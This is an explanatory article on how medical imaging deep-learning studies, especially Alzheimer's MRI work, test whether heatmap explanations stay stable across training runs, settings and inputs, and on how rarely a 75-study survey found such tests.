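# How often medical deep-learning studies test the robustness of their explanations: what surveys of the literature have found

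## What is an explanation of a medical model, and what makes it robust?

In deep learning, a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations, learns to make predictions from examples by adjusting thousands or millions of numbers called weights. In medicine the examples are scans, signals or patient records, and the task is often diagnosis. Nobody can tell how a network reached an answer by reading its weights, so researchers often present the prediction with an explanation, an account of why the model gave that output. For a scan, the explanation is usually a heatmap laid over the image, with bright colours marking the areas that counted most. For a patient record, it may be a ranking of features such as age or blood pressure. An explanation is robust if it stays much the same when something that should not matter changes, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting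 weights.

The usual argument for explanations, made in the December 2025 survey *Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease*, is that clinicians need to understand a decision as much as they need the decision itself. Explanations also help developers find faults in a model. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays partly from the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Explanations revealed this fault, which accuracy figures had not shown.

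In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They used 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. Before training, they applied skull-stripping, a routine step in which software deletes everything outside the brain. The network classified about 82% of scans correctly, but its heatmaps were brightest along the outer contour of the brain, the edge that skull-stripping had cut. A neurologist would expect them to highlight the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in the disease.

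Tinauer and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on scans with the skull left in. Accuracy fell to about 71%, and the heatmaps highlighted different areas. Their correlation with the earlier maps was 0.13 (1 would be a perfect match), and the areas of highest relevance overlapped by about 1%. The scans came from the same people, and the heatmaps were made with the same method. The explanation may have been unreliable, or it may have correctly reflected a change in the network. Deciding which requires some vocabulary and a basic understanding of how heatmaps are made.

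### How the common methods work

Most explanation methods produce an attribution map, which scores each part of the input by importance. The methods differ in how they calculate the scores.

In occlusion, the analyst covers a small patch of the scan, runs the network again and records how far the predicted probability of Alzheimer's drops. Repeating this across the whole scan gives a map of the drops. The result depends on the size of the patch and on what fills it. A scan with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop may be caused by the square itself rather than by the loss of what it hides.

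Gradient methods instead compute how much the output score would change if each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) became slightly brighter. This is fast, but the maps tend to be noisy, and where the score has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for voxels that matter. Tinauer and colleagues used a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the output score itself backwards through the network, and each unit divides what it receives among its inputs according to their contribution. In the basic version, the voxel scores add up to the output score.

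Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Such a network turns a scan into a stack of small feature maps, each marking where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps from a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, and averages the gradient over each map to find how strongly that pattern raises the score for the chosen diagnosis. The heatmap is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is a feature map and αₖ its averaged gradient. Software then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the scan, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like smooth blobs and cannot show fine detail.

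LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the network's behaviour around a single image with a linear model. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, switches off random subsets of them, and records the network's prediction for each altered image. It then fits the linear model to those predictions and takes each patch's coefficient as its importance. Because the subsets are random, two runs on the same scan and network can give different importances.

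SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, and is common for patient records as well as images. Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk of dementia when it has no information, 60% from age alone, 70% from a memory test alone and 90% from both. Age adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 15. The memory test adds 20 or 30, which averages 25. Together the two values account for the full 40-point increase. With many features there are too many combinations to try, so software has to approximate the values.

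An attention map displays weights from inside the network. An attention module computes a weight for each part of the input, or of an intermediate result, and parts with high weights count for more in later calculations. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) note in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a survey of 75 brain-imaging studies, that it is still disputed whether these weights measure importance, since later layers can change their input considerably.

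### Added afterwards or built in

Occlusion, gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are post hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree, whose own structure supplies the explanation. Attention modules also belong in this group in most classifications, because the designer has to add them before training.

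*Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) describes networks with explanations built in. One network for grading osteoarthritis predicts ten clinical findings from the image, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and works out the grade from those findings. A clinician can correct a finding and see how the grade changes. Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with typical examples learned for each diagnosis, and researchers have applied one to Alzheimer's disease. These explanations can still be unreliable. The paper reports that the score for a clinical finding can carry information beyond that finding. It also reports that noise or image compression can corrupt a prototype network's similarity scores, so even a built-in explanation can lack robustness.

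Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as a heatmap over one patient's scan, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. Tinauer and colleagues produced both, as individual maps and as averages over the test scans. Averaging smooths out variation, so a global map can stay stable even when individual patients' maps change, and the individual map is the one that matters when treating a patient.

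### Four properties of one scan

Take a single patient's scan from the Alzheimer's example, with the prediction "Alzheimer's disease" and a heatmap over it.

To judge the *robustness of the explanation*, researchers can retrain the network from a new random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights, and check whether the bright areas of the heatmap for the same scan stay in place. They can repeat the check after changing the method's settings, the preprocessing or the training dataset, or after changing the scan itself very slightly. This last check tests continuity, the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations.

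*Fidelity*, which many authors call faithfulness, is how accurately the heatmap reflects what the network uses. If erasing the bright areas doesn't change the prediction, the heatmap probably highlights the wrong areas.

*Plausibility* is an explanation's agreement with clinicians' expectations or the medical literature. An early Alzheimer's study, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019), gives the typical reasoning that it seems reasonable to find relevance in the hippocampus because the disease is known to affect it. Plausibility can also be quantified, as in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), which measures how much heatmaps from three methods overlap with a map of the disease from a large meta-analysis.

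The *robustness of the model* is a separate property, and testing it doesn't require a heatmap. A robust model would, for example, still predict "Alzheimer's disease" if the patient had been in a different scanner. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) studied this property in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*. They compared a network with a much simpler statistical model on scans from the same Alzheimer's database, while varying the split of the data, the mix of men and women in training and the stage of disease. A study like theirs can have "robustness" in its title without testing the robustness of an explanation.

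A heatmap that depends on the random seed is flawed, because the seed carries no information about any patient. The skull-stripping result is harder to interpret. Skull-stripping removes part of the image, and accuracy differed by ten percentage points, so the network had changed and a faithful heatmap should have changed with it. The correlation of 0.13 is a good reason not to treat either heatmap as a picture of the disease, but it is weak evidence against the method that produced them.

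The maps along the brain's edge looked odd but may have been faithful. Tinauer and colleagues reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the shape. When they trained new networks on these scans, accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. Shape is therefore enough for the task, which indirectly supports the maps but doesn't show that the original network used only shape.

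### Why a plausible heatmap is not enough

An explanation can be plausible and robust without containing any information about the network. For example, software that highlighted the hippocampus on every scan, whatever the network did, would produce perfectly robust heatmaps that are plausible for Alzheimer's disease. Some real methods come close to this. Munroe and colleagues cite tests in which guided backpropagation, a popular gradient method, still produced convincing maps after the testers had replaced the network's learned weights with random ones.

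A heatmap that covers a tumour or other lesion does not prove that the network used the lesion, though this is especially easy to assume because the lesion seems so obviously the right place to look. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, lists other possible causes of the overlap, including the structure of the image, the preprocessing, and built-in tendencies of the network. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports that in a common collection of brain tumour scans, the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A network trained on that collection could use both the tumour and the rest of the image, and a heatmap centred on the tumour would then miss part of what the network used.

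*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested models that handle both medical images and text. It measured overlap by comparing their heatmaps with regions marked by radiologists, and influence by covering the image patch by patch to see whether the patches highlighted in the heatmap affected the output. Every one of these models failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all the tests. The gap between plausibility and fidelity should therefore be measured case by case rather than treated as a fixed defect of heatmaps.

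A plausible map can also fail to be robust. Munroe and colleagues report evidence that Alzheimer's networks trained identically except for their random starting weights gave markedly different explanations. The likely reason is that the disease affects many regions and, as Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out, a classifier may need only some of them to perform at its best. One network could rely on the hippocampus and another on the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces that widen as the brain shrinks), and an expert would find either map plausible.

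Retraining a network and checking whether its explanations change is a fair test of medical heatmaps, because people use them to draw conclusions about more than the network. A researcher who reports a brain region as a marker of disease, or a doctor who takes the bright area as evidence about the patient, needs a finding that does not depend on a random seed. If it does, it hardly matters to them whether the network or the explanation method is to blame. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying VXAI*, a survey of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, that explanations of separately trained networks need not agree. Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, and accurate explanations of them would then differ. This is right if the only question is how one particular network works.

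### One word, several meanings

Authors use terms for the robustness of explanations loosely. Dembinsky and colleagues found "continuity", "stability" and "robustness" all used for the idea that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They chose "continuity", partly to avoid confusion with the robustness of models. "Consistency" can mean either that a method gives the same result when run twice on the same network and input, or that separately trained networks yield matching explanations.

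Surveys of the same field differ on what counts as robustness. Munroe and colleagues introduce continuity as an example of robustness, then assess the two as separate properties. They class the random-weights test as a check of fidelity, whereas another survey, *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, describes the same work as a check of robustness. Such choices affect which studies a survey counts as having tested robustness.

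From here on, "robustness" on its own means how little an explanation changes when the training run, settings, preprocessing, dataset or input changes in ways that should not matter. "Stability" means the same thing, and "continuity" means robustness to changes in the input only. A "survey" is a review of the literature, and a "study" is one of the papers it reviewed.

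## How is the robustness of an explanation tested?

Every robustness check compares explanations from before and after a change that should not matter. If the network stays the same, an unstable explanation points to a problem with the explanation method or to a network that reacts erratically to its input. If the researchers have trained a new network, the explanations may differ because they accurately reflect a difference between the two networks, as in the skull-stripping example.

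### New training runs

The simplest retraining check changes only the random seed and keeps the architecture, data, explanation method and scan the same. The seed sets the network's starting weights and usually also the order of the training examples.

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, used this design for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, changing only the seed between the ten. This gave them 90 networks in all, and ten maps to compare for any ECG and diagnosis. The networks performed well on all nine diagnoses, so poor training is unlikely to explain differences between their maps.

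Many studies already have several networks to compare because they use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts and train five networks, each time leaving out a different part to measure accuracy. Any two of these networks share three quarters of their training data. Their starting weights normally differ too, so differences between their maps could come from either the data or the starting weights.

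Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, separated the effects of the data split and the starting weights in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They compared networks from five different folds, and then five networks trained on the first fold with different starting weights. The maps varied about as much in both comparisons, so the data split added little variation.

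A failed retraining check does not show whether the network or the explanation method is at fault. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that visual inspection cannot distinguish an error in the model's reasoning from an error in the explanation method either.

This ambiguity undermines the use of the check to rank explanation methods. In 2019, Eitel and Ritter ranked four methods by training an Alzheimer's network ten times and measuring how much each method's maps varied between runs. In their 2022 survey, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that such a ranking works only if the network relies on the same regions every time, and their own earlier study had found a network that did not.

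The solution is to test the explanation method on a fixed network before retraining, as the 2019 study did. Its method works on maps of grey matter, the brain tissue that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. With the network's weights frozen, software searches for the smallest smooth region where artificially restoring grey matter makes the network classify patients as healthy, and that region is the explanation. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues varied the method's settings, the patients' visits and the dataset without retraining, and found the method stable. Because they did this before comparing retrained networks, they had good grounds for attributing the differences that then appeared to the networks.

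### New settings

Most explanation methods have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the patch size in occlusion or the layer from which Grad-CAM takes its feature maps. To test the effect of these settings, researchers change one at a time while keeping the network and the scan fixed. If the explanation changes a lot, it partly reflects the analyst's choice.

Changing some settings also changes what the map measures. A large occlusion patch measures the importance of a whole stretch of brain, and a small patch that of a few voxels, so the two maps can differ without either being wrong. A fair check therefore compares neighbouring values that an analyst could just as well have picked. In the 2019 study, neighbouring values of the four settings gave similarities of 0.90 or more, where 1 is a perfect match, with one exception. At the extreme value of one setting, the highlighting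 spread thinly over almost the whole brain and the map's similarity to the others fell below 0.40, although the regions it picked out still looked much the same by eye.

Other settings, such as the number of random samples that LIME or SHAP draws, only control precision. More samples are better, so an analyst can raise the number until the map stops changing. Arends and colleagues tuned their methods this way, stopping when further changes had no visible effect, and they note that objective criteria for the choice are still lacking. Methods that use random samples also need the simplest check, which is to run them twice on the same network and scan with nothing changed. A plain gradient map passes this check automatically because its calculation involves no randomness.

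Researchers can also vary the model's settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. This requires retraining, so a failure is as ambiguous as in the seed check. Researchers also have less reason to expect the same explanation, because a deeper network may solve the task differently.

### New preprocessing, new patients

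Researchers can preprocess scans with or without skull-stripping, which the previous section described. They can also change the brain atlas, a standard map that divides the brain into named regions. Studies of brain activity often average the signal within each region before passing it to the network, so the network's inputs depend on the atlas. Switching to a finer atlas requires new inputs and a new network, but the patients and the original scans stay the same.

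Explanations based on two different atlases may divide the brain differently, with one scoring 100 regions and the other 400. The analyst has to project both onto the voxels, or onto larger anatomical areas, before comparing them. If the explanations disagree, a claim such as "this region distinguishes people with autism" depends on the atlas, but this does not show that the explanation method is faulty. Munroe and colleagues cite one example of this dependence. Some studies use an atlas only at the end, to summarise a finished voxel map by region. Changing the atlas at that stage tests only the summary, because the network stays the same.

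Researchers can check an explanation on another dataset or hospital in two ways. They can train a second network on the new hospital's patients and compare its maps with the old ones, but this changes the scanner, the mix of patients and the network all at once, and any of them could explain a difference. Or they can apply the original network to the new patients. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues took this second approach, applying networks trained on a North American collection to scans from an Australian one. However, the software ran for a different number of steps on the Australian scans, which may account for some of the difference between the maps.

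Since the two hospitals have different patients, only group averages can be compared, and passing the test gives little evidence about whether one patient's map is reliable. The test is more useful to researchers looking for markers of disease, because a finding that recurs in a second hospital is less likely to be peculiar to the first. But if both hospitals prepare their scans with the same software, an artefact of that software can also recur.

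### Small changes to the input

To test continuity, researchers add a disturbance to the scan that is too faint to matter, such as slight random noise, without changing the network. They should also confirm that the prediction stayed nearly the same, since a faithful map ought to change if the prediction does. One Alzheimer's study that Munroe and colleagues describe disturbed 50 scans in this way and averaged the distance between the maps before and after.

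Artificial noise can look unlike anything a scanner produces. Researchers can instead use pairs of similar real scans, for example from two patients or from one patient at two visits. These pairs are realistic, but they may differ for medical reasons, particularly if the disease has progressed between visits.

Instead of adding random noise, adversarial checks use software to search for the small change to the scan that alters the map most while leaving the prediction the same. Dembinsky and colleagues also describe the reverse attack, which changes the prediction but not the map, so that a wrong answer comes with a reassuring explanation. An explanation can pass a test with random noise and fail an adversarial check, because random noise is unlikely to produce the worst case. A failure proves that a damaging input exists, but not that one would ever occur in a hospital without somebody making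 it.

A related attack alters the network's weights instead of the scan. Small, carefully chosen changes can transform the explanations while barely affecting the predictions, so a developer could use them to hide that a model relies on something it should not.

In the cleanest of these checks, the tester adds a constant to the input and adjusts the first layer to cancel it exactly. All later calculations, including the prediction, stay the same, so any change in the map comes from the explanation method.

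### Two tests that measure something else

Lists of robustness checks often include the weight randomisation test, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tester computes a map from the trained network, then replaces the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computes the map again. The tester continues down the network one layer at a time until no trained weights are left, comparing each new map with the original. A second version randomises only one layer, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, mentions a variant that shuffles a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

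This test resembles a robustness check in that both change one thing and compare two maps, which is probably why they so often appear together. Unlike in a robustness check, the map should change, because random weights destroy what the network has learned. High similarity is therefore a failure. The test measures whether the map depends on the learned weights at all, which is a minimum requirement of fidelity.

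The retraining check also replaces all the weights, but there the map should stay the same. This is because a retrained network has learned the task again, while a randomised one can no longer perform it.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a companion test that randomises the training labels. The tester shuffles the diagnoses among the patients and trains a new network until it has memorised them, with more than 95% accuracy on the training set. Its accuracy on new patients is no better than chance. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps contain no information about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

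The same paper shows why looking at the maps is not enough. An edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without any network or training, produced pictures strikingly similar to the maps from some popular methods. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation, which also produced convincing maps from random weights, and from its variants.

A method that fails the weight randomisation test in one setting may pass it in another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, guided backpropagation passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. A likely reason is that a picture of a single object on a plain background contains little else to highlight, whether the network is trained or random. Medical images vary in this respect, and a result from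 ordinary photographs may not apply to brain scans.

The other common test is whether different explanation methods agree. Researchers keep the network and the scan fixed and compare, for example, an occlusion map with a gradient map. Because these methods calculate different quantities, both can be correct and still disagree. Arends and colleagues, who compared 12 methods, therefore treat the correlation between two methods as a sign of how alike they are, not of how faithful either one is.

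Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because some methods compute nearly the same thing. On many common networks, basic layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input, so a study that reports agreement between these two has in effect counted one method twice. Comparing methods is still useful, because a region that appears in the maps of several unrelated methods is a better candidate for follow-up than one that appears in a single map. But the comparison doesn't show whether any of the maps would stay similar with a different random seed.

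### Measuring similarity

Suppose two training runs give four brain regions the scores a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and b = (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). The same two regions matter most in both runs, but in the opposite order. The table applies the common measures to this example. In the formulas, ā and b̄ are the average scores, A and B are the sets of top-scoring regions in each run, n is the number of regions in a set, and d is the physical distance between two places in the brain.

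| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²) | 0.32 / 0.36 = 0.89 |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × √Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²) | 0.07 / 0.11 = 0.64 |
| L2 distance | √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² | √0.08 = 0.28 |
| Dice overlap, top two regions | 2n(A∩B) / (n(A) + n(B)) | 4 / 4 = 1 |
| Dice overlap, top region only | the same | 0 / 2 = 0 |
| Hausdorff distance, top region only | max(h(A,B), h(B,A)), where h(A,B) is the largest distance d from any point of A to its nearest point in B | the distance between the first two regions |

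For the two distances, 0 is a perfect match and larger values are worse. For the other measures, 1 is a perfect match.

Cosine similarity compares the pattern of the scores and is unaffected by their overall size. It tends to be fairly high for maps without negative scores, even when one of them contains no information. A blank map that gives each of the four regions 0.25 has a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the first run, not far below the 0.89 between the two runs.

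Pearson correlation removes this problem by subtracting the average first, so it measures whether the same regions score above average in both maps. However, empty background raises it. If the analyst adds 96 regions that score zero in both runs, the correlation in the example rises from 0.64 to 0.89, although the four original regions have not changed. Brain scans contain a lot of empty space, so it matters whether a study computed the correlation over the whole image or only inside the brain.

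L2 distance is risky for comparing explanation methods because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both maps by ten makes the distance ten times larger. In Eitel and Ritter's comparison, the distance between runs for three of the methods was about a tenth of the distance for occlusion, and *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) attributes this to the larger area that occlusion covers.

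Dice overlap does not take into account the exact scores, and it depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses for top regions. It also does not measure how far a region has moved. If the top region moves from the hippocampus to the neighbouring amygdala, the overlap is zero, just as it would be if it had moved to the back of the head. The Hausdorff distance distinguishes these cases because it measures how far apart the regions are, in millimetres. However, it is very sensitive to outliers, so a single stray voxel far from the others can make two otherwise identical maps look far apart.

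For small changes to the input, researchers often report the worst case instead of a typical one. If E(x) is the explanation for scan x, and x̃ is an altered scan that differs from x by at most a small amount ε, the maximum sensitivity is

max ‖E(x̃) − E(x)‖ over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance such as L2, and 0 means that no permitted change to the scan affects the map. Software can't test every possible change, so it tests a sample and reports the largest change in the map, though the true maximum may be higher. A related measure of continuity compares pairs of different scans from the dataset. It divides the distance between their explanations by the distance between the scans and reports the largest ratio. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues caution that such measures also depend on the kind of disturbance, so a study that uses random noise and one that uses blurring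 may reach different conclusions about the same method.

### What counts as a pass

With a threshold of 0.8, the two runs in the example pass on cosine similarity and the overlap of the top two regions, but fail on Pearson correlation and the overlap of the top region. With a threshold of 0.6, they also pass on Pearson correlation. A statement that explanations "were stable across runs" means little unless the study names its measure and threshold, preferably chosen before the researchers saw the results.

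The right measure depends on what people will do with the explanation. For example, a researcher who reports the two most important regions would reach the same conclusion from either run, but the place a doctor looks would change from one run to the next if they checked only the brightest spot.

Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with real maps. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores instead of their values. Some methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the prediction. For two such methods, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores. Many published heatmaps show only the size of the scores, and heatmaps of that kind would hardly have changed.

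There is no agreed threshold for robustness, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that few of the measures in use have a clear standard for what is good enough. A sensible alternative is to compare the result with a difference that should matter, such as the difference between patients. In the 2019 Alzheimer's study, maps from the same network had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between different patients and 0.94 between visits by one patient. If maps from two training runs are less similar than maps from two patients, the seed affects the map more than the patient does, which is hard to defend whatever the exact number. The comparison in that study was imperfect because Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues calculated the patient similarities from single scans but compared training runs using group maps made with other settings. It is still far more informative than a round-number threshold such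 as 0.8.

The result also depends on how a study combines correlations across patients. Arends and colleagues followed the usual practice of averaging them over ECGs, seeds and diagnoses. An average of 0.9 can include a few patients whose maps changed completely, and reporting the worst case as well would reveal them.

### A picture that never changes

Suppose the imaginary software that highlights the hippocampus on every scan displays exactly the same picture for every patient and every model. In any of the robustness checks, the cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and Dice overlap would all be 1, and the L2 distance, Hausdorff distance and maximum sensitivity would all be 0, so no measure in the table could distinguish it from a perfectly robust explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about an explanation that names the same concept for every input.

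Milder versions of this occur in practice. An edge detector produces a different picture for each patient, but it would also pass any retraining check because its output does not depend on the network. In Eitel and Ritter's comparison, guided backpropagation was among the most consistent methods, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues connect this with the finding that its maps hardly depend on the weights. There is a similar hint in the ECG study, where SmoothGrad produced the most consistent maps across seeds and was also one of three methods whose maps kept some resemblance to the originals after complete randomisation.

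This is the best reason for running the weight randomisation test alongside the robustness checks, even though the test measures something else. The constant picture and the edge detector would both fail it. Comparing explanations between patients also helps, but it catches only the constant picture, which has a similarity of 1 between any two patients, just as it does between two training runs.

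## How many brain-imaging studies tested robustness?

The clearest count comes from the 2024 survey by Munroe and colleagues. They collected 75 studies that applied deep learning to brain images and explained the resulting models. Of these, 13 (17%) evaluated the robustness of their explanations. That figure depends on what counts as a robustness test, but the survey describes the individual studies in enough detail for readers to recount them under other definitions.

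### From 1,488 articles to 75 studies

Munroe and colleagues searched PubMed, Web of Science, Google Scholar and arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review. An article had to match one term from each of three groups, covering explanation (such as "explainable" or "counterfactuals"), the technology ("deep learning", "neural network") and the brain ("neuroimaging", "neuroradiology"). The search terms did not include "robustness" or "stability", so the search did not favour studies that had tested robustness.

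Munroe and colleagues found 712 articles on PubMed, 188 on arXiv and 88 on Web of Science. Google Scholar returned 1,000, its upper limit, and they screened the first 500 because the later results were irrelevant. Of these 1,488 articles, 241 passed a check of the title and abstract, and 62 remained after the team read the full texts and removed duplicates. An updated search added 13 more. The numbers 62 and 13 also appear in the robustness result, but they coincidentally count unrelated groups.

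Munroe and colleagues included only studies that involved people and used MRI, CT or PET scans. They allowed images of tissue taken after death, but not recordings of the brain's electrical or magnetic activity. They left out theses, reviews, articles not in English, articles without peer review, and explanations of any model other than a neural network. They also excluded poor work, such as studies whose explanations nobody could reasonably interpret. Because this removed some of the weakest studies, the share that tests robustness in the whole field may be lower than 17%.

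Most of the 75 studies classify diseases, especially Alzheimer's. About 30 used scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public collection of data from volunteers followed over several years. Other studies predict a person's age or sex from a brain scan, outline tumours, or identify which task someone was doing in the scanner.

### Checks against biology were more common

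Munroe and colleagues also recorded whether researchers had checked the biological validity of each study's explanations, meaning whether the explanations capture the real disease process. Biological validity is similar to plausibility but stricter, since an explanation can match clinicians' expectations when those expectations are wrong. Researchers did not check biological validity in 26 of the 75 studies and checked it only qualitatively in 31, typically by noting that the highlighted regions had appeared in earlier research. Several studies of brain activity used Neurosynth, an online tool that finds keywords associated with a brain map, and compared the keywords with the literature.

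The remaining 18 studies compared their explanations numerically with some kind of ground truth. Four made the most direct comparison, using people who developed Alzheimer's while ADNI was following them. These studies subtracted each person's later scan from the earlier one to map what had changed in the brain, then measured how well the explanation matched that map. Six studies used outlines or volumes of tumours, lesions or brain structures, two used meta-analyses and one used tissue examined after death.

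Some of the 18 comparisons are weaker than the term "ground truth" suggests. Two studies correlated their explanations with scores on cognitive tests. A good correlation shows that the explanation changes with the severity of the disease, but not that it highlights the right part of the brain.

Numerical comparisons can reveal faults that a general impression of plausibility would miss. The 2026 survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes two successive studies of networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. In the first, the researchers did not critically examine whether the highlighted areas made biological sense. In the follow-up, the heatmaps correlated strongly with known signs of ageing, such as the volume of the ventricles. However, the networks had not used some other known signs, and the maps were misleading about the role of the cerebellum.

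Of the 75 studies, 49 checked biological validity in some way, almost four times as many as tested robustness. Studies rarely did both. Only two of the studies that Munroe and colleagues cite for testing robustness are among the 18 with a numerical comparison.

The difference is largest for models that generate images. One type alters a patient's scan until it looks healthy and presents the alteration as the explanation. Such models and two related families of methods account for 19 of the 75 studies. These 19 studies supplied ten of the 18 numerical comparisons with a ground truth, but none of them was cited for robustness. Their explanations may match the disease better than a typical heatmap does, as Munroe and colleagues report for several of them, but none of these studies shows whether a second training run would produce the same alteration.

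### What the researchers changed

Munroe and colleagues report that 13 studies tested robustness, but their passage on robustness cites only 11. The table sorts those 11 by what the researchers changed. The 2019 Alzheimer's study by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues appears in four rows, so the second column adds up to 14.

| What changed | Studies | Studies with a similarity measure | Measures used |
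|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 3 | 2 | Cosine similarity; correlation |
| Preprocessing (brain atlas) | 2 | 0 | None listed |
| Cross-validation folds | 4 | 4 | Correlation with Dice overlap; agreement between top regions; inner product; cosine similarity |
| Starting weights | 2 | 2 | L2 distance with agreement between top regions; cosine similarity |
| Settings of the model or explanation method | 2 | 2 | Number of important regions; cosine similarity |
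| Members of an ensemble | 1 | 1 | Dice overlap with Hausdorff distance |

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions the researchers combine, so comparing its members resembles a retraining check.

The survey's table of quantitative measures includes only eight of the 11 studies. It omits the two that changed the brain atlas and one that changed the dataset. Each of the eight used a different measure or combination of measures, so nobody can average their results or rank their models by stability. Some measures are also easy to satisfy. For example, the number of important regions can stay the same even when the regions themselves change.

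The 11 studies cover few medical problems. Four concern autism and three Alzheimer's disease. Two predict sex, one predicts age, and one predicts scores on cognitive and clinical tests. None deals with tumours, bleeding in the brain, Parkinson's disease or schizophrenia, although the full set of 75 studies includes all of these.

Munroe and colleagues do not say which two studies bring the total to 13. One may be the Alzheimer's study by Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, which ran the test on 50 slightly disturbed scans mentioned earlier and which the survey lists under continuity. The other may be a study cited for the finding that skull-stripping alters explanations. Adding both gives 13, but this may be chance. Munroe and colleagues describe the robustness tests as comparing population-level explanations, which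 summarise many people, while Nigri and colleagues compared maps of single scans.

### How the rate moves with the definition

The next table recounts the studies under narrower and broader definitions, using the survey's own descriptions.

| What counts as a robustness test | Studies | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| The survey's stated total | 13 | 17% |
| Studies cited in the robustness passage | 11 | 15% |
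| The same, plus the continuity study | 12 | 16% |
| Cited studies with a similarity measure | 8 | 11% |
| Comparison of networks trained separately on the same dataset | 6 | 8% |
| Change of starting weights with the data split unchanged | 2 | 3% |
| Small change to the input | 1 | 1% |

One Alzheimer's study among the 75 could also count under an even broader definition. It applied Grad-CAM to lower layers of its network and found that the maps became more detailed but followed the edges in the image. This was a change of settings, even if the researchers wanted a sharper picture and were not testing stability. Adding this study, the continuity study and the skull-stripping study to the 11 gives 14 of the 75, or 19%.

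The lower rows are more informative for someone deciding whether to believe a published heatmap. Most of these studies trained a network on one dataset and drew conclusions about the brain from the network's explanations. Those conclusions might change if the network were trained again, and six of the 75 studies examined this possibility. Only two isolated the effect of the starting weights, and both concern Alzheimer's disease.

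The emphasis on population-level explanations is also a limitation, because an average can stay stable while individual maps change. The survey therefore contains very little evidence on how much one patient's explanation depends on the training run.

### What the tests found

Munroe and colleagues report results for only five of the 11 studies. For the other six, including three of the four that compared cross-validation folds, they name the type of test and usually the measure, but not the outcome. The survey is therefore much better evidence of how often researchers test robustness than of how often explanations pass those tests.

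The favourable results come from tests that changed the dataset. Munroe and colleagues write that three studies compared models trained on different sources of data and all found stable explanations, but in one of the three, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues instead applied their ADNI-trained networks to the Australian scans without retraining. For their five networks, the cosine similarity between the maps from the two collections ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

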